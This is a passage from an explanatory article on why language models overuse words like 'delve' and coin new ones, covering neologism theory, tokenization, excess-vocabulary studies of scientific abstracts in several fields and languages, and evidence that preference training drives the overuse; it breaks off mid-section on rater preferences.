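# Words from language models: new and overused vocabulary and its effect on human language

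## What counts as a new word, and how does a language model choose its words?

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known chatbots that run on them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, readers have noticed that such systems overuse some existing words and invent new ones. Cokyasar found in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) that the centuries-old verb "delve" rose from 0.7 to 8.1 occurrences per million words in the abstracts of engineering papers. The adjective "actorive" did not exist in English until a chatbot began using it in a discussion of linguistics, which Rips described in *"Actorive"??*, a May 2026 guest post on the blog Language Log.

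The claim that "AI is changing the language" can cover different cases. "Delve" is an existing word that became more common, while "actorive" is a new word, and most words coined that way don't spread.

### From a single use to general use

In linguistics, lexical innovation is the entry of new words, or new uses of old words, into a language. A new word starts as a nonce word (also called a "nonce-formation" or "ad-hoc formation"), which someone forms for one occasion and which may never occur again. It becomes a neologism when other people begin to use it, and remains one for as long as most speakers still find it new.

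Schmid (2008), in *New Words in the Mind*, divides the process by which a new word enters the language into three stages: creation, consolidation and establishing. When a speaker creates a word, the conversation around it usually makes its meaning clear enough. During consolidation, the word reaches people who never heard that conversation, and its meaning, spelling and pronunciation can all shift. Once the word is established, speakers recognise it without help from the context. The timing differs from person to person, so a word that is new to one reader may be familiar to another. Without a signal from the writer, a reader often cannot tell a new word from an old one they don't know. Someone who meets "actorive" in a fluent paragraph about grammar has this problem.

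A new word that spreads successfully is usually thought to follow an S-shaped curve. Its use grows slowly at first among a few early adopters who mostly know one another, accelerates as looser acquaintances carry it into other groups, and levels off when most people who will ever adopt it have done so. Würschinger (2021), in *Social Networks of Lexical Innovation*, followed 99 English neologisms through about 30 million Twitter posts and found that raw counts can badly overstate how widely a word has spread. "Alt-left" was used reasonably often, but nearly all of its use came from a single community of like-minded people. To exclude isolated coinages, Würschinger tracked each word only from the first week in which more than two interactions contained it. This threshold is low, and most innovations still soon fall into disuse.

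Researchers draw the line between nonce words and neologisms in different places. Botezat, Freixa and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping neology*, argue that the definition depends on the theory behind it. Rossini and van der Plas (2026), in *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms*, treat a nonce word as a neologism at its earliest stage. They have a good reason, because the same rules produce both and nobody can tell when a word is coined whether it will last. For words from chatbots, the narrower definition of a neologism is still more useful, because it requires that other people adopt the word, which model output alone cannot show.

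Deciding whether a word is new takes work. Rossini and van der Plas started from 527 million Reddit posts, which contained 124.6 million distinct strings of characters. They filtered out known vocabulary, typing errors and foreign words, then had several language models classify the rest, which left 1,021 candidates. One of the two then checked every candidate by hand and accepted 599. Many of the rejected candidates were two ordinary words without a space, such as "datingapp". The filters also removed real neologisms, and the procedure found only 20 of 53 that dictionaries and similar sources date to after 2015. How new a word seems also depends on the source. Nam, Lee and Jung (2025), in *Detection and Description of Neologisms in Korean Lexicography*, mention a Korean word for a red bean pastry that appeared in blogs in 2012 but not in newspapers until 2021. A word's absence from a dictionary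 is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot invented it.

Schmid also discusses hypostatization, the effect by which the existence of a word suggests to people that there is a thing for it to name. Many office workers had a vague sense that email was keeping them from their real work, and the noun "infomania" makes that feeling seem like a condition a person can have. Nouns have this effect more strongly than adjectives. The effect matters for false terms because the thing named need not be real. Science fiction writers, for example, rarely explain a hyperdrive, but readers imagine the machine when they see the word.

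A marker word is an existing word whose frequency rose sharply after chatbots came into use, such as "delve", "underscore" or "intricate". It does not count as a lexical innovation, because the word already existed and its meaning may not have changed. The term applies only to large bodies of text, not to a single one. Cokyasar, who tracked 31 marker words, says that such frequencies cannot identify any individual article as machine-written. There is no single official list of marker words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, distinguish studies that select their marker words in advance from studies that identify them from the data. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a study of papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction, warn that a list that works for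 one year soon goes out of date.

### The ordinary ways of making a word

People rarely make words out of nothing. They mostly rework what the language already has, and a handful of methods cover most cases:

| Method | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | A prefix or suffix joins an existing word | "deplatform" |
| Compounding | Two whole words join | "deepfake" |
| Blending | Parts of two words fuse | "maskne", from "mask" and "acne" |
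| Abbreviation | Only fragments of a longer phrase remain | Korean "gapbunssa", a sudden awkward silence |
| Borrowing | A word arrives whole from another language | "mukbang", from Korean |
| New meaning | An old form acquires another sense | "Karen", for an entitled white woman |

The Korean abbreviation, which keeps one syllable from each of three words, comes from *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a test of how well language models understand and form new Korean words. The other examples are from Rossini and van der Plas. Kim and colleagues also have a separate category for words not built from existing material, which speakers make by playing with sounds or the shapes of letters.

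New meanings are the hardest of these to find by computer. A program that searches for unfamiliar strings misses the new meaning of "Karen". Nam and colleagues give a similar case in Korean, where the word for "storm" has come to mean "extreme", as in "storm growth".

"Actorive" is a derivation, "actor" plus "-ive", on the pattern of "agentive". Readers who know the parts of a new word cannot always work out its meaning. Schmid cites a dictionary study of 396 neologisms from 1958 to 1973, in which 39% had meanings from the start that their parts did not predict.

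### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model can write a word that was not in the text it learned from because it works with tokens, which are often pieces of words. The idea goes back to machine translation, where neural systems once had a fixed vocabulary of some 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could produce no others. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, got around this limit by adapting byte pair encoding, a data compression method.

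The procedure starts with single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this as many times as the designer wants. Common words end up as one symbol, while rare words stay in several pieces. In one of the paper's examples, the training list has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merges produce "r" with the end mark, then "lo", then "low", then "er" with the end mark. The word "lower" is not on the list, but the system can write it as two symbols, "low" and "er" with the end mark.

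Splitting words into parts suits rare words. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words from their German training text and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. Only a few could not be split into parts that a translator could handle.

The model then generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, and the program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This is all that "choosing" a word means, and the pick usually involves chance. The rule for picking also affects which words appear. In an invented example where each verb is one token, a model gives "examines" a probability of 0.4 after "This paper", "explores" 0.3 and "delves" 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. A common rule, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their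 probabilities to sum to one. With k = 3, each probability is divided by 0.8, so "delves" rises from 0.1 to 0.125, or one paper in eight. Another setting, the temperature, flattens or sharpens the whole distribution before the pick.

For a word in pieces, the probabilities multiply. If a model splits "actorive" into "actor" and "ive", then at any given point in a text

$$P(\text{actorive}) = P(\text{actor}) \times P(\text{ive} \mid \text{actor}).$$

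If the first factor is 0.02 and the second is 0.01 (again, invented numbers), the model produces the word about once in 5,000 tries. It can do so even though the training text never contained the word, because many other words there ended in "-ive", some of them in similar contexts, and that can be enough to raise the second factor well above zero. The sampling procedure does not check the result against a dictionary.

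In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) looked for new words in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose training text they could search. About 0.22% of the words it produced, roughly one in 450, appeared neither in that training text nor earlier in the passage. One example was "IKEA-ness". Human writing from the same kind of source had the same rate of new words. Allowing less probable tokens or raising the temperature made the generated text more novel, measured over whole sequences of words, but each change lowered its quality, at least by the researchers' rough automatic measure.

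The phrase "never read" should be used with caution. Linguists used to assume that children do not hear forms like "becomed", so a child who says one must have made it up. That assumption fails for GPT-2, whose training text contained the wrong regular forms of all 92 basic irregular English verbs. Nobody can safely call a form new to one of today's models just because it looks odd, since outsiders usually cannot search the training text. Even a form that is new to the model may already exist in the language.

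### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model guesses the next token of real text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. A model with only this training should use "delve" about as often as its training text did in similar contexts.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) outlines the usual sequence for training a chatbot. Pretraining comes first, then instruction tuning, which makes the model respond more like an assistant, and then preference training, which steers it towards answers that people rate higher. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes how raters repeatedly compare two answers and pick the better one. In many systems, a second model learns to imitate these choices and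 then scores answers in the raters' place.

After pretraining, which rewards a model for matching human text, preference training rewards it for producing answers that score highly. If high-scoring answers happen to share some vocabulary, this training can make those words more probable. Raters judge whole answers, so this can happen without anyone meaning to promote a word.

### A possible circuit

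All this suggests a loop in which models use certain words unusually often, some people who encounter those words begin to use them, and the resulting text becomes training material for later models. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, fits this idea into the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's theory of language change, in which each speaker builds a personal version of the language by selecting from what they hear. Han argues that models change the mix from which people select, but people still do the selecting and can ignore a word or turn against it.

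Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Testing model output is fairly straightforward, since researchers can have models and people write comparable texts and count the words and grammatical features in each. Han cites matched collections that show real differences in vocabulary and grammar. Exposure is harder to measure because most conversations with chatbots are private, and people also encounter a model's words in articles and emails that someone else drafted with its help.

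Text written by a model can be mistaken for human use. When "delve" becomes more frequent in published papers, authors may have absorbed the word or pasted in text from ChatGPT, and the printed page looks the same either way. Han therefore gives more weight to settings where people produce words without the model, such as spontaneous speech or an experiment that tests people after their conversation with a chatbot has ended. Even there, a rise in frequency could have other causes, such as ordinary language change. The computational linguist Tom Juzek told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show".

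The return to training is the most speculative link. Han draws it as a dashed line and treats it as a possibility that the rest of the argument does not depend on. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* says only that AI-influenced text may amplify the shifts if later models learn from it.

The circuit should also work much better for old words than for new ones. Millions of people who never meet can talk to the same model, so a small excess of "delve" reaches all of them at once. "Actorive" came up in one man's conversation, so it would spread only if it recurred in other people's conversations, or if Rips used it and someone else picked it up from him.

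## How much has written vocabulary changed since ChatGPT?

Most of the evidence on how chatbots have changed written language comes from scientific abstracts. Databases hold millions of them going back decades, so researchers can compare recent wording with wording from before ChatGPT. By 2024, several hundred existing words had become far more common than earlier trends would predict. The number of papers written with a chatbot's help is harder to establish, and estimates for the same year differ by a factor of two or more.

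### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from studies of excess deaths, which compare the deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. It applies the method to the words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

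For each word and each year, they counted the abstracts that contained the word and divided by the number of abstracts published that year. Repetition makes no difference, so an abstract that uses "crucial" five times counts once. They then projected what the share would have been in 2024 without chatbots. The projection uses the shares in 2021 and 2022 and leaves out 2023, when chatbots could already have had an effect. If $f$ is the share in a given year, the expected share for 2024 is

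$$p = f_{2022} + 2\max(f_{2022} - f_{2021},\ 0).$$

For example, a hypothetical word found in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022 would have an expected share of 2.3% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula uses its 2022 share as the expected share, which keeps the estimate cautious.

The excess frequency is the observed share minus the expected share. It was 5.2 percentage points for "potential" and 3.7 for "crucial". Rare words can never show a large gap, so Kobak and colleagues also divided the observed share by the expected one. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected and "underscores" about 14 times.

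Vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Up to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point, although "zika" was 40 times as common as expected in 2017. In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 190 words passed the threshold they had set for an excess word, compared with 454 in 2024.

The two waves had different kinds of words. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words and style words, without seeing each word's year. The excess words of the Covid years were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Content words were mostly nouns. In 2024, almost all the excess words were style words. There were 379 of these, and two thirds were verbs. A new disease explains why more abstracts mention remdesivir, but "showcasing"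 fits a paper on any subject, so a new research topic can't easily explain its rise.

### From excess words to a share of papers

If people who don't use a chatbot still write "potential" as often as the old trend predicts, the extra 5.2 percentage points must come from abstracts that a chatbot drafted or edited. Chatbots would then have drafted or edited at least 5.2% of all abstracts. The real share is higher, because some of those abstracts don't contain "potential" and others would have contained it anyway.

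Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set detects more chatbot-processed abstracts than counting a single word. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 13.6 percentage points using 291 rarer style words, and 13.4 using ten common ones, including "additionally", "insights" and "within". They averaged the two and concluded that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. For comparison, the same calculation with four words for Covid-19 gave 6.9% in 2021, when research on the disease peaked.

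The figure of 13.5% is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, published newer data and a tighter formula. Let $q$ be the observed share of texts that contain a word, $p$ the share expected without chatbots, $m$ the share among texts that a chatbot processed, and $\beta$ the proportion of texts that a chatbot processed. Then

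$$q = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta m,$$

and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{q-p}{m-p} \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

Nobody can observe $m$ in published papers, but it is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. Setting $m$ to 1 makes the fraction as small as possible, so the result is a lower bound.

The word "these" appeared in half of all abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected third, so $q = 0.50$ and $p = 0.33$. The lower bound on the share of abstracts processed with a language model is therefore $0.17/0.67$, or about 25%, while the simple gap is 17%. If 80% of processed abstracts contained "these" (an invented figure), the true share would be $0.17/0.47$, or 36%.

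Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation for sets of marker words of different sizes, discarded the sets with too much statistical error, and kept the one that gave the highest bound. The best sets were usually so large that nearly every recent text contained at least one of their words. $m$ must then be close to 1 and the bound close to the true value, so they treat the result as an estimate of how many texts a chatbot wrote or edited.

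They applied it to 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. For abstracts, the estimate was 31% in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, it was 52%, 77% and 89% over the same periods. The new formula accounts for much of the increase from 13.5% to 31% for 2024, though the two studies also used different collections of papers.

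A paper counts towards the 89% if a chatbot changed any part of it, even if it only polished a few paragraphs. A chatbot is also more likely to leave a marker word in a longer text. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each one. In December 2025 they estimated that chatbots had processed 68% of the Discussion passages and 32% of the Methods passages.

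In another family of studies, researchers have a model generate text, measure its word frequencies, and estimate what mixture of human and machine writing best matches the published record. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, made a population-level estimate of this kind for 1,121,912 preprints and papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues list their results for September 2024 as 23% of computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and 9% of abstracts in the Nature portfolio of journals.

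The weak point of the mixture method is its machine-written sample, since nobody knows which models and instructions authors used. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applied the method to consumer complaints, press releases and job postings. Its machine-written sample came from having a model shorten real complaints and then expand them again. On test mixtures with a known share of machine text, its estimates were off by less than 3.3%, but that accuracy holds only for machine text produced in a similar way. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%. The main advantage of the excess method is that it needs no machine-written sample.

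### Other fields and another language

The change extends beyond biomedicine. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) tracked 12 marker words across six scholarly databases from 2015 to 2024, and in the main text of more than 2.4 million PubMed Central papers from 2021 to July 2025. The percentage increases are large because the words were rare to begin with. In Scopus, a large index of research papers, "delve" rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, from 0.07% to 1.05% of papers. "Underscore" had a smaller percentage increase but spread to far more papers, appearing in about 3% of PubMed Central full texts in 2022 and nearly 30% in 2025.

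Kousha and Thelwall also found that marker words had begun to appear together. In 2022, 7% of full texts containing "delve" also contained "underscore", and in 2024, 59% did. "Underscore" had become more common overall by then, but it still appeared in only about a fifth of papers. One would expect this clustering if a chatbot had reworked whole documents, but it is harder to explain if authors were picking up one fashionable word at a time.

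*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) tracked 80 terms across 1.25 million articles from MDPI, a publisher whose journals cover most of science. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of articles containing "enhance" rose from 28% to 65%, and the share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%. The average rise for the 80 terms was 12 percentage points in the journal *Information* but 2 in *Universe*, a physics and astronomy journal. Thirty of the terms, including "delve", became less common in 2025.

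Engineers have changed their wording too. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, examined 149,452 abstracts that the American Society of Civil Engineers published between 2000 and 2025. They estimate that chatbots influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. These figures may be a little high, because many of the words they used as markers of chatbot influence were already becoming more common before 2022. They used long-term trends to choose those words, but made the estimate by comparing each year directly with 2022.

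A stricter count, which required an abstract to contain at least two common and two rare marker words, gave 11.9% and 18.8%. The same rule flagged fewer than 1% of abstracts from before ChatGPT on average, and 1.5% in 2022, all of them false alarms.

The vocabulary of Korean journal abstracts has also changed, even though chatbots learn from more English than any other language. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) examined 398,296 Korean abstracts published in 2,282 journals between 2018 and August 2026. Because a Korean verb takes many forms, Lee counted all the forms of a word together. The abstracts showed no excess vocabulary, meaning words used more often than expected, in 2023. The excess appeared in late 2024, about a year after the English abstracts of the same articles had begun to change, then rose steeply through 2025 and levelled off in mid-2026.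 By 2026, the verb "sisahada" ("suggest") was in 21.4% of abstracts, against an expected 5.3%.

Lee found evidence against translation from English drafts as the main cause of the Korean shift. Features typical of translated Korean became rarer as the marker words spread, and the shift also appeared, though less often, in articles whose English abstracts contained no marker words.

| Texts | Source | Method | 2024 | 2025 |
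|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts (PubMed) | Kobak and colleagues | Simple gap | 13.5% | – |
| Biomedical abstracts (PubMed Central) | Holzwarth and colleagues | Tighter formula | 31% | 53% |
| Full biomedical papers | Holzwarth and colleagues | Tighter formula | 52% | 77% |
| Civil engineering abstracts | Sanger and Maurer | Rise since 2022 | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Korean abstracts | Lee | Simple gap | 7.8% | 20.6% |
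| Korean abstracts | Lee | Tighter formula | – | 41.9% |

The last two rows apply different formulas to the same abstracts. For 2026 the two results are even further apart, at 33.0% and 72.1%. Fields or countries can therefore be compared only when the researchers used the same formula. The lower figures in the table are not evidence that civil engineers avoid chatbots.

### Were older words replaced?

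If "delve" replaced "investigate", authors would be saying the same things in different words. In *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) checked whether 32 marker words had replaced their synonyms. For each word, they took synonyms from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, had ChatGPT choose the five best suited to academic writing, and compared how often each synonym occurred in PubMed abstracts in 2020 and 2024. They counted occurrences per million words so that longer abstracts could not inflate the result.

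In most cases, use of the synonyms rose as well. "Crucial" did not replace "essential" or "critical", and "underscore" rose along with "emphasize" and "highlight". Galpin and colleagues conclude that recent abstracts contain more statements that earlier authors would have left out, such as claims that a result matters. ChatGPT helped choose the synonyms, though, and may have tended to pick words that it overuses.

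"Important" was an exception and became less common. This led Galpin and colleagues to look for other words that had declined both in PubMed and in abstracts they had asked ChatGPT to rewrite. They found 13, including "clearly" and the verb "declare". Most had drifted down or fluctuated over many years, without a change as sudden as the jump in the marker words.

Kousha and Thelwall paired each marker word with a traditional alternative, and some of the alternatives also rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, although they describe them as relatively stable. "Investigate" rose by only 9%, but "highlight" rose by 86%, from 5.1% to 9.4% of papers in Scopus. That is more than four percentage points, while "underscore" gained fewer than three. "Enhance", their alternative to "heighten", nearly doubled, and it is one of the strongest marker words in both the MDPI and the civil engineering studies.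 Words like "highlight" and "enhance" can't serve as a control, because chatbots seem to have increased their use too.

In Korean, the new wording looks more like a replacement for the old. Lee found that plain expressions such as "araboda" ("look into") had fallen to a quarter of their expected frequency by 2026. Abstracts that used the new wording were also less likely to use the old. The plain verb "salpyeoboda" ("look at") appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising marker word and 12.7% of those without one. In English, at least some connecting words have declined in a similar way. The share of MDPI articles containing "thus" fell from 59% in 2021 to 53% in 2025.

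### What else could raise the count

All these estimates depend on a guess about how people would have written if chatbots had never existed. Researchers can check part of that guess by pretending that ChatGPT came out earlier. Lee applied the method to years before its release, when the true excess was zero, and found a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points, compared with 33.0 points in 2026. Lee also chose the marker words from one half of the journals and measured them in the other half. Otherwise, words that rose by chance would get into the set and inflate the result.

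Longer abstracts are another possible source of error, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. The average civil engineering abstract grew from 150 words in 2000 to 200 in 2025. When Lee adjusted for length, the Korean figure for 2026 fell by about a seventh.

Changes in research topics are harder to rule out. Lee corrected for them in two ways. Keeping only the words that three language models all classed as style words cut the excess from 33.0 points to 14.7. Comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar earlier abstract from the same journal left it at 34.1. The first correction probably overstates the effect of topics, because it also shrinks the set of words, and a smaller set appears in fewer abstracts whatever the cause.

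Direct evidence also shows that chatbots produce these words. Lee had five models write 1,437 Korean abstracts. Of 27 rising words and expressions, the models used 24 at least about as often as real authors did in 2026, and they hardly ever used most of the declining ones. But when Lee asked the models only to polish a text, they added too few of the rising words to explain the change, even if every author in Korea had used a chatbot this way.

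The most serious difficulty is that writers who have picked up a chatbot's words and use them without its help also raise $q$, so the formula counts their papers as processed. Kobak and colleagues expect this human effect to be much smaller and slower, and Holzwarth and colleagues agree, but neither group measured it. Some researchers have found marker words rising in speech too, so the effect is unlikely to be zero.

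If unaided authors have picked up even a little chatbot vocabulary, the newer estimates could be much too high. In one calculation, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 marker words and found at least one of them in 95% of full papers from 2025. They estimated from this set that chatbots had processed 68% of the papers, which implies that they expected about 84% to contain a marker word without chatbots. If unaided authors had picked up enough of the words to raise that share to 90%, the same formula would give an estimate of 50%.

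Holzwarth and colleagues tested their formula on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. However, the simulated human writers never changed their habits, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the formula works when people's habits change. Surveys offer some outside support. In mid-2025, the publisher Wiley found that more than 70% of its respondents used language models for help with writing, close to the 77% estimated for full papers that year.

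Other errors push the estimates down. Authors can delete words they recognise as typical of chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of processed papers in 2025 at 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, with 28% in the UK and 85% in South Korea. Kobak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 and suggest that native speakers may use chatbots just as much but be better at noticing and removing words typical of them.

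The comparison between countries shows another problem with the expected share. In 2022, 92% of papers from English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 words, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. Much of the excess therefore came from authors in other countries adopting words that native speakers already used. If the authors who don't use chatbots are mostly native speakers, they would use these words more often than the average author did before 2023. The formula would then set $p$ too low, and the estimate would be too high.

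Lee cites a broader objection from Topaz and Bahl, who argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use chatbots. This is a fair objection to exact percentages, but it weakens the finding that vocabulary changed much less, because that finding rests on simple counts and appears in every large collection of papers described here.

### Outside research papers

There is less evidence about other kinds of writing. The widest survey, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compares news articles from 2020–2021 with articles from 2023–2024. For each language, it tracks the 20 content words that a model overused most. These words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15.1%, while comparable words that the model did not overuse fell by 4.5%. The 15.1% rise is far smaller than that of "delve" in scientific writing.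 Korean was one of the 8 languages with a decline, which the study attributes to changes in the collection's news sources. Timing may also have contributed, since Korean academic writing did not shift until late 2024.

Student writing changed much more. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) compared essays from an online course written before ChatGPT with essays written at least a year after its release. "Delve" and "foster" became about ten times as common. The essays also became more repetitive, as the number of different words divided by the total number of words fell from 0.617 to 0.577. Sanger and Maurer found the opposite in civil engineering abstracts. There, the same ratio had been falling for two decades but rose in 2024, mostly in the abstracts they had flagged as probably influenced by a chatbot. The ratio depends heavily on text length, so the two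 results may not conflict, but together they are evidence against the simple claim that chatbots make everyone's vocabulary poorer.

Signs of language models' influence are weaker on Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that models revising articles used more long words and fewer forms of the verb "to be". Real articles have changed in the same direction since 2020. Long words have become substantially more common in their opening sections, but forms of "to be" have declined only marginally. Either change could have causes other than language models.

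In politics, the clearest measurement is of punctuation. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, in press releases from members of the US Congress. Their frequency was stable for four years and then more than doubled in 2025. Czuma had planned to look for a change after ChatGPT's release, but the rise came more than two years later, so he treats the link to chatbots as exploratory. After the 2024 election, many congressional offices also hired new staff, who may punctuate differently.

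## Why do models overuse certain words?

Word counts from published papers show which words chatbots overuse, but not why they overuse "delve" and "intricate" in particular. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) calls this the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation. The most likely explanation is preference training, but the evidence for "delve" is still indirect. The clearest case is "goblin", whose overuse OpenAI traced to a reward in its own training.

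### Twenty-one words

Juzek and Ward first counted words in 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and found about 7,300 that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the largest increases, they discarded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise they could not explain.

Some of these had nothing to do with chatbots. "Mash", for example, became ten times as common, but ChatGPT does not overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals. Juzek and Ward counted each form of a word separately, so the 21 include four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore".

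Juzek and Ward listed several possible causes, which could act together. The overused words might have been common in ChatGPT's pretraining data, or in the sample conversations that developers use to turn a model into a chatbot. The design of the network might make them more likely, as might an algorithm such as the one that splits text into tokens. Requests for scientific writing might prompt the model to use them. People who rated answers might have preferred them, and settings such as the temperature might also affect how often they appear. Companies publish little about their training data or their raters, so Juzek and Ward could test most of these causes only indirectly.

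### Is it the training text?

If ChatGPT had simply copied its training text, the words should be about as common in ordinary writing as in its output. Juzek and Ward compared its abstracts with four large collections of text. For six of the words, the rates per million words were:

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | arXiv abstracts | Mostly news | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
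| delves | 183.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Most of the 21 words are far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of the four collections, and "delves" is more than 50 times as common. Juzek and Ward write that ChatGPT's rates far exceed those in all four collections, but "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common in arXiv abstracts, and "boasts" is more common in news. ChatGPT may have picked up these four words from other kinds of writing and used them in biomedical abstracts, where they are rare.

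The four collections also leave out much of the web. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines another chatbot habit, emphatic self-correction of the form "not X but Y", and names advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages as one likely source. Nobody has checked whether "delve" is common in those kinds of text.

A change in word use between two OpenAI models makes pretraining text a less likely explanation. When Juzek and Ward gave the same summaries to the later GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 occurrences per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. The English available for pretraining can't have changed that much in so short a time. OpenAI may have acted to reduce "delve", or raters may have come to dislike it, but the company hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell.

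### Models before and after feedback

The ideal way to test whether human feedback causes the overuse would be to train the same model twice, with and without that feedback, but most universities can't afford to. A rough substitute is to compare two versions of one of Meta's Llama models. Meta releases some of them both as a "base" version, which has only been through pretraining, and as a version trained further to be a chatbot.

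Juzek and Ward measured how well the base and chat versions of Llama 2 could predict the human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts. They used per-word entropy, which is lower when text is easier to predict. The human abstracts were slightly easier for the base version to predict (1.616 against 1.633), but ChatGPT's were clearly easier for the chat version (0.886 against 1.051). The chat version's further training probably explains this difference, since the two versions share an architecture and many algorithms.

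This is weak evidence about particular words because the measure covers whole abstracts, and the chat version could be responding to sentence structure or anything else typical of chatbots. The pattern is also less clear in newer models. For the chat version of Llama 3, the two scores were almost equal, and for Llama 3.1, ChatGPT's abstracts were already easier for the base version.

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared how often two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, used particular words. They had each version continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts, which produced more than two million words per version. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the Base text to 124.9 in the Instruct text, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4.

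Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to chatbots. So most of the words that people complain about became more common somewhere between Base and Instruct.

The exact percentages are less reliable. In a sample of this size, a rate of 0.6 per million is at most one or two occurrences, so a few more in the Base text would have greatly reduced the percentage for "nuanced". The list also includes "radar" and "theanine" because a few of the abstracts were about them.

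The comparison also can't isolate preference training, because Instruct had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider these unlikely causes. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, immediately before and after preference training. Across three sets of test questions, "seems to be" and its variants became 4.1 times as frequent and "appears to be" 2.1 times, while "possibly" rose by only a fifth.

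The ratings in that experiment came from another language model, so a word habit can pass from one model to another without a human rater. Rewarding hedging may have been sensible, though, since a cautious description of an unclear picture is often better. The figures are also total counts, so longer answers could explain part of the increase.

### Do raters like these words?

If preference training is the cause, raters should tend to choose answers that contain the words. Juzek and Ward first tested this in 2024 with 201 participants from India. Each participant read pairs of short abstracts of the same paper, both written by ChatGPT, and chose the better one. In the pairs that tested this, one abstract contained at least three of the 21 words and the other contained none.

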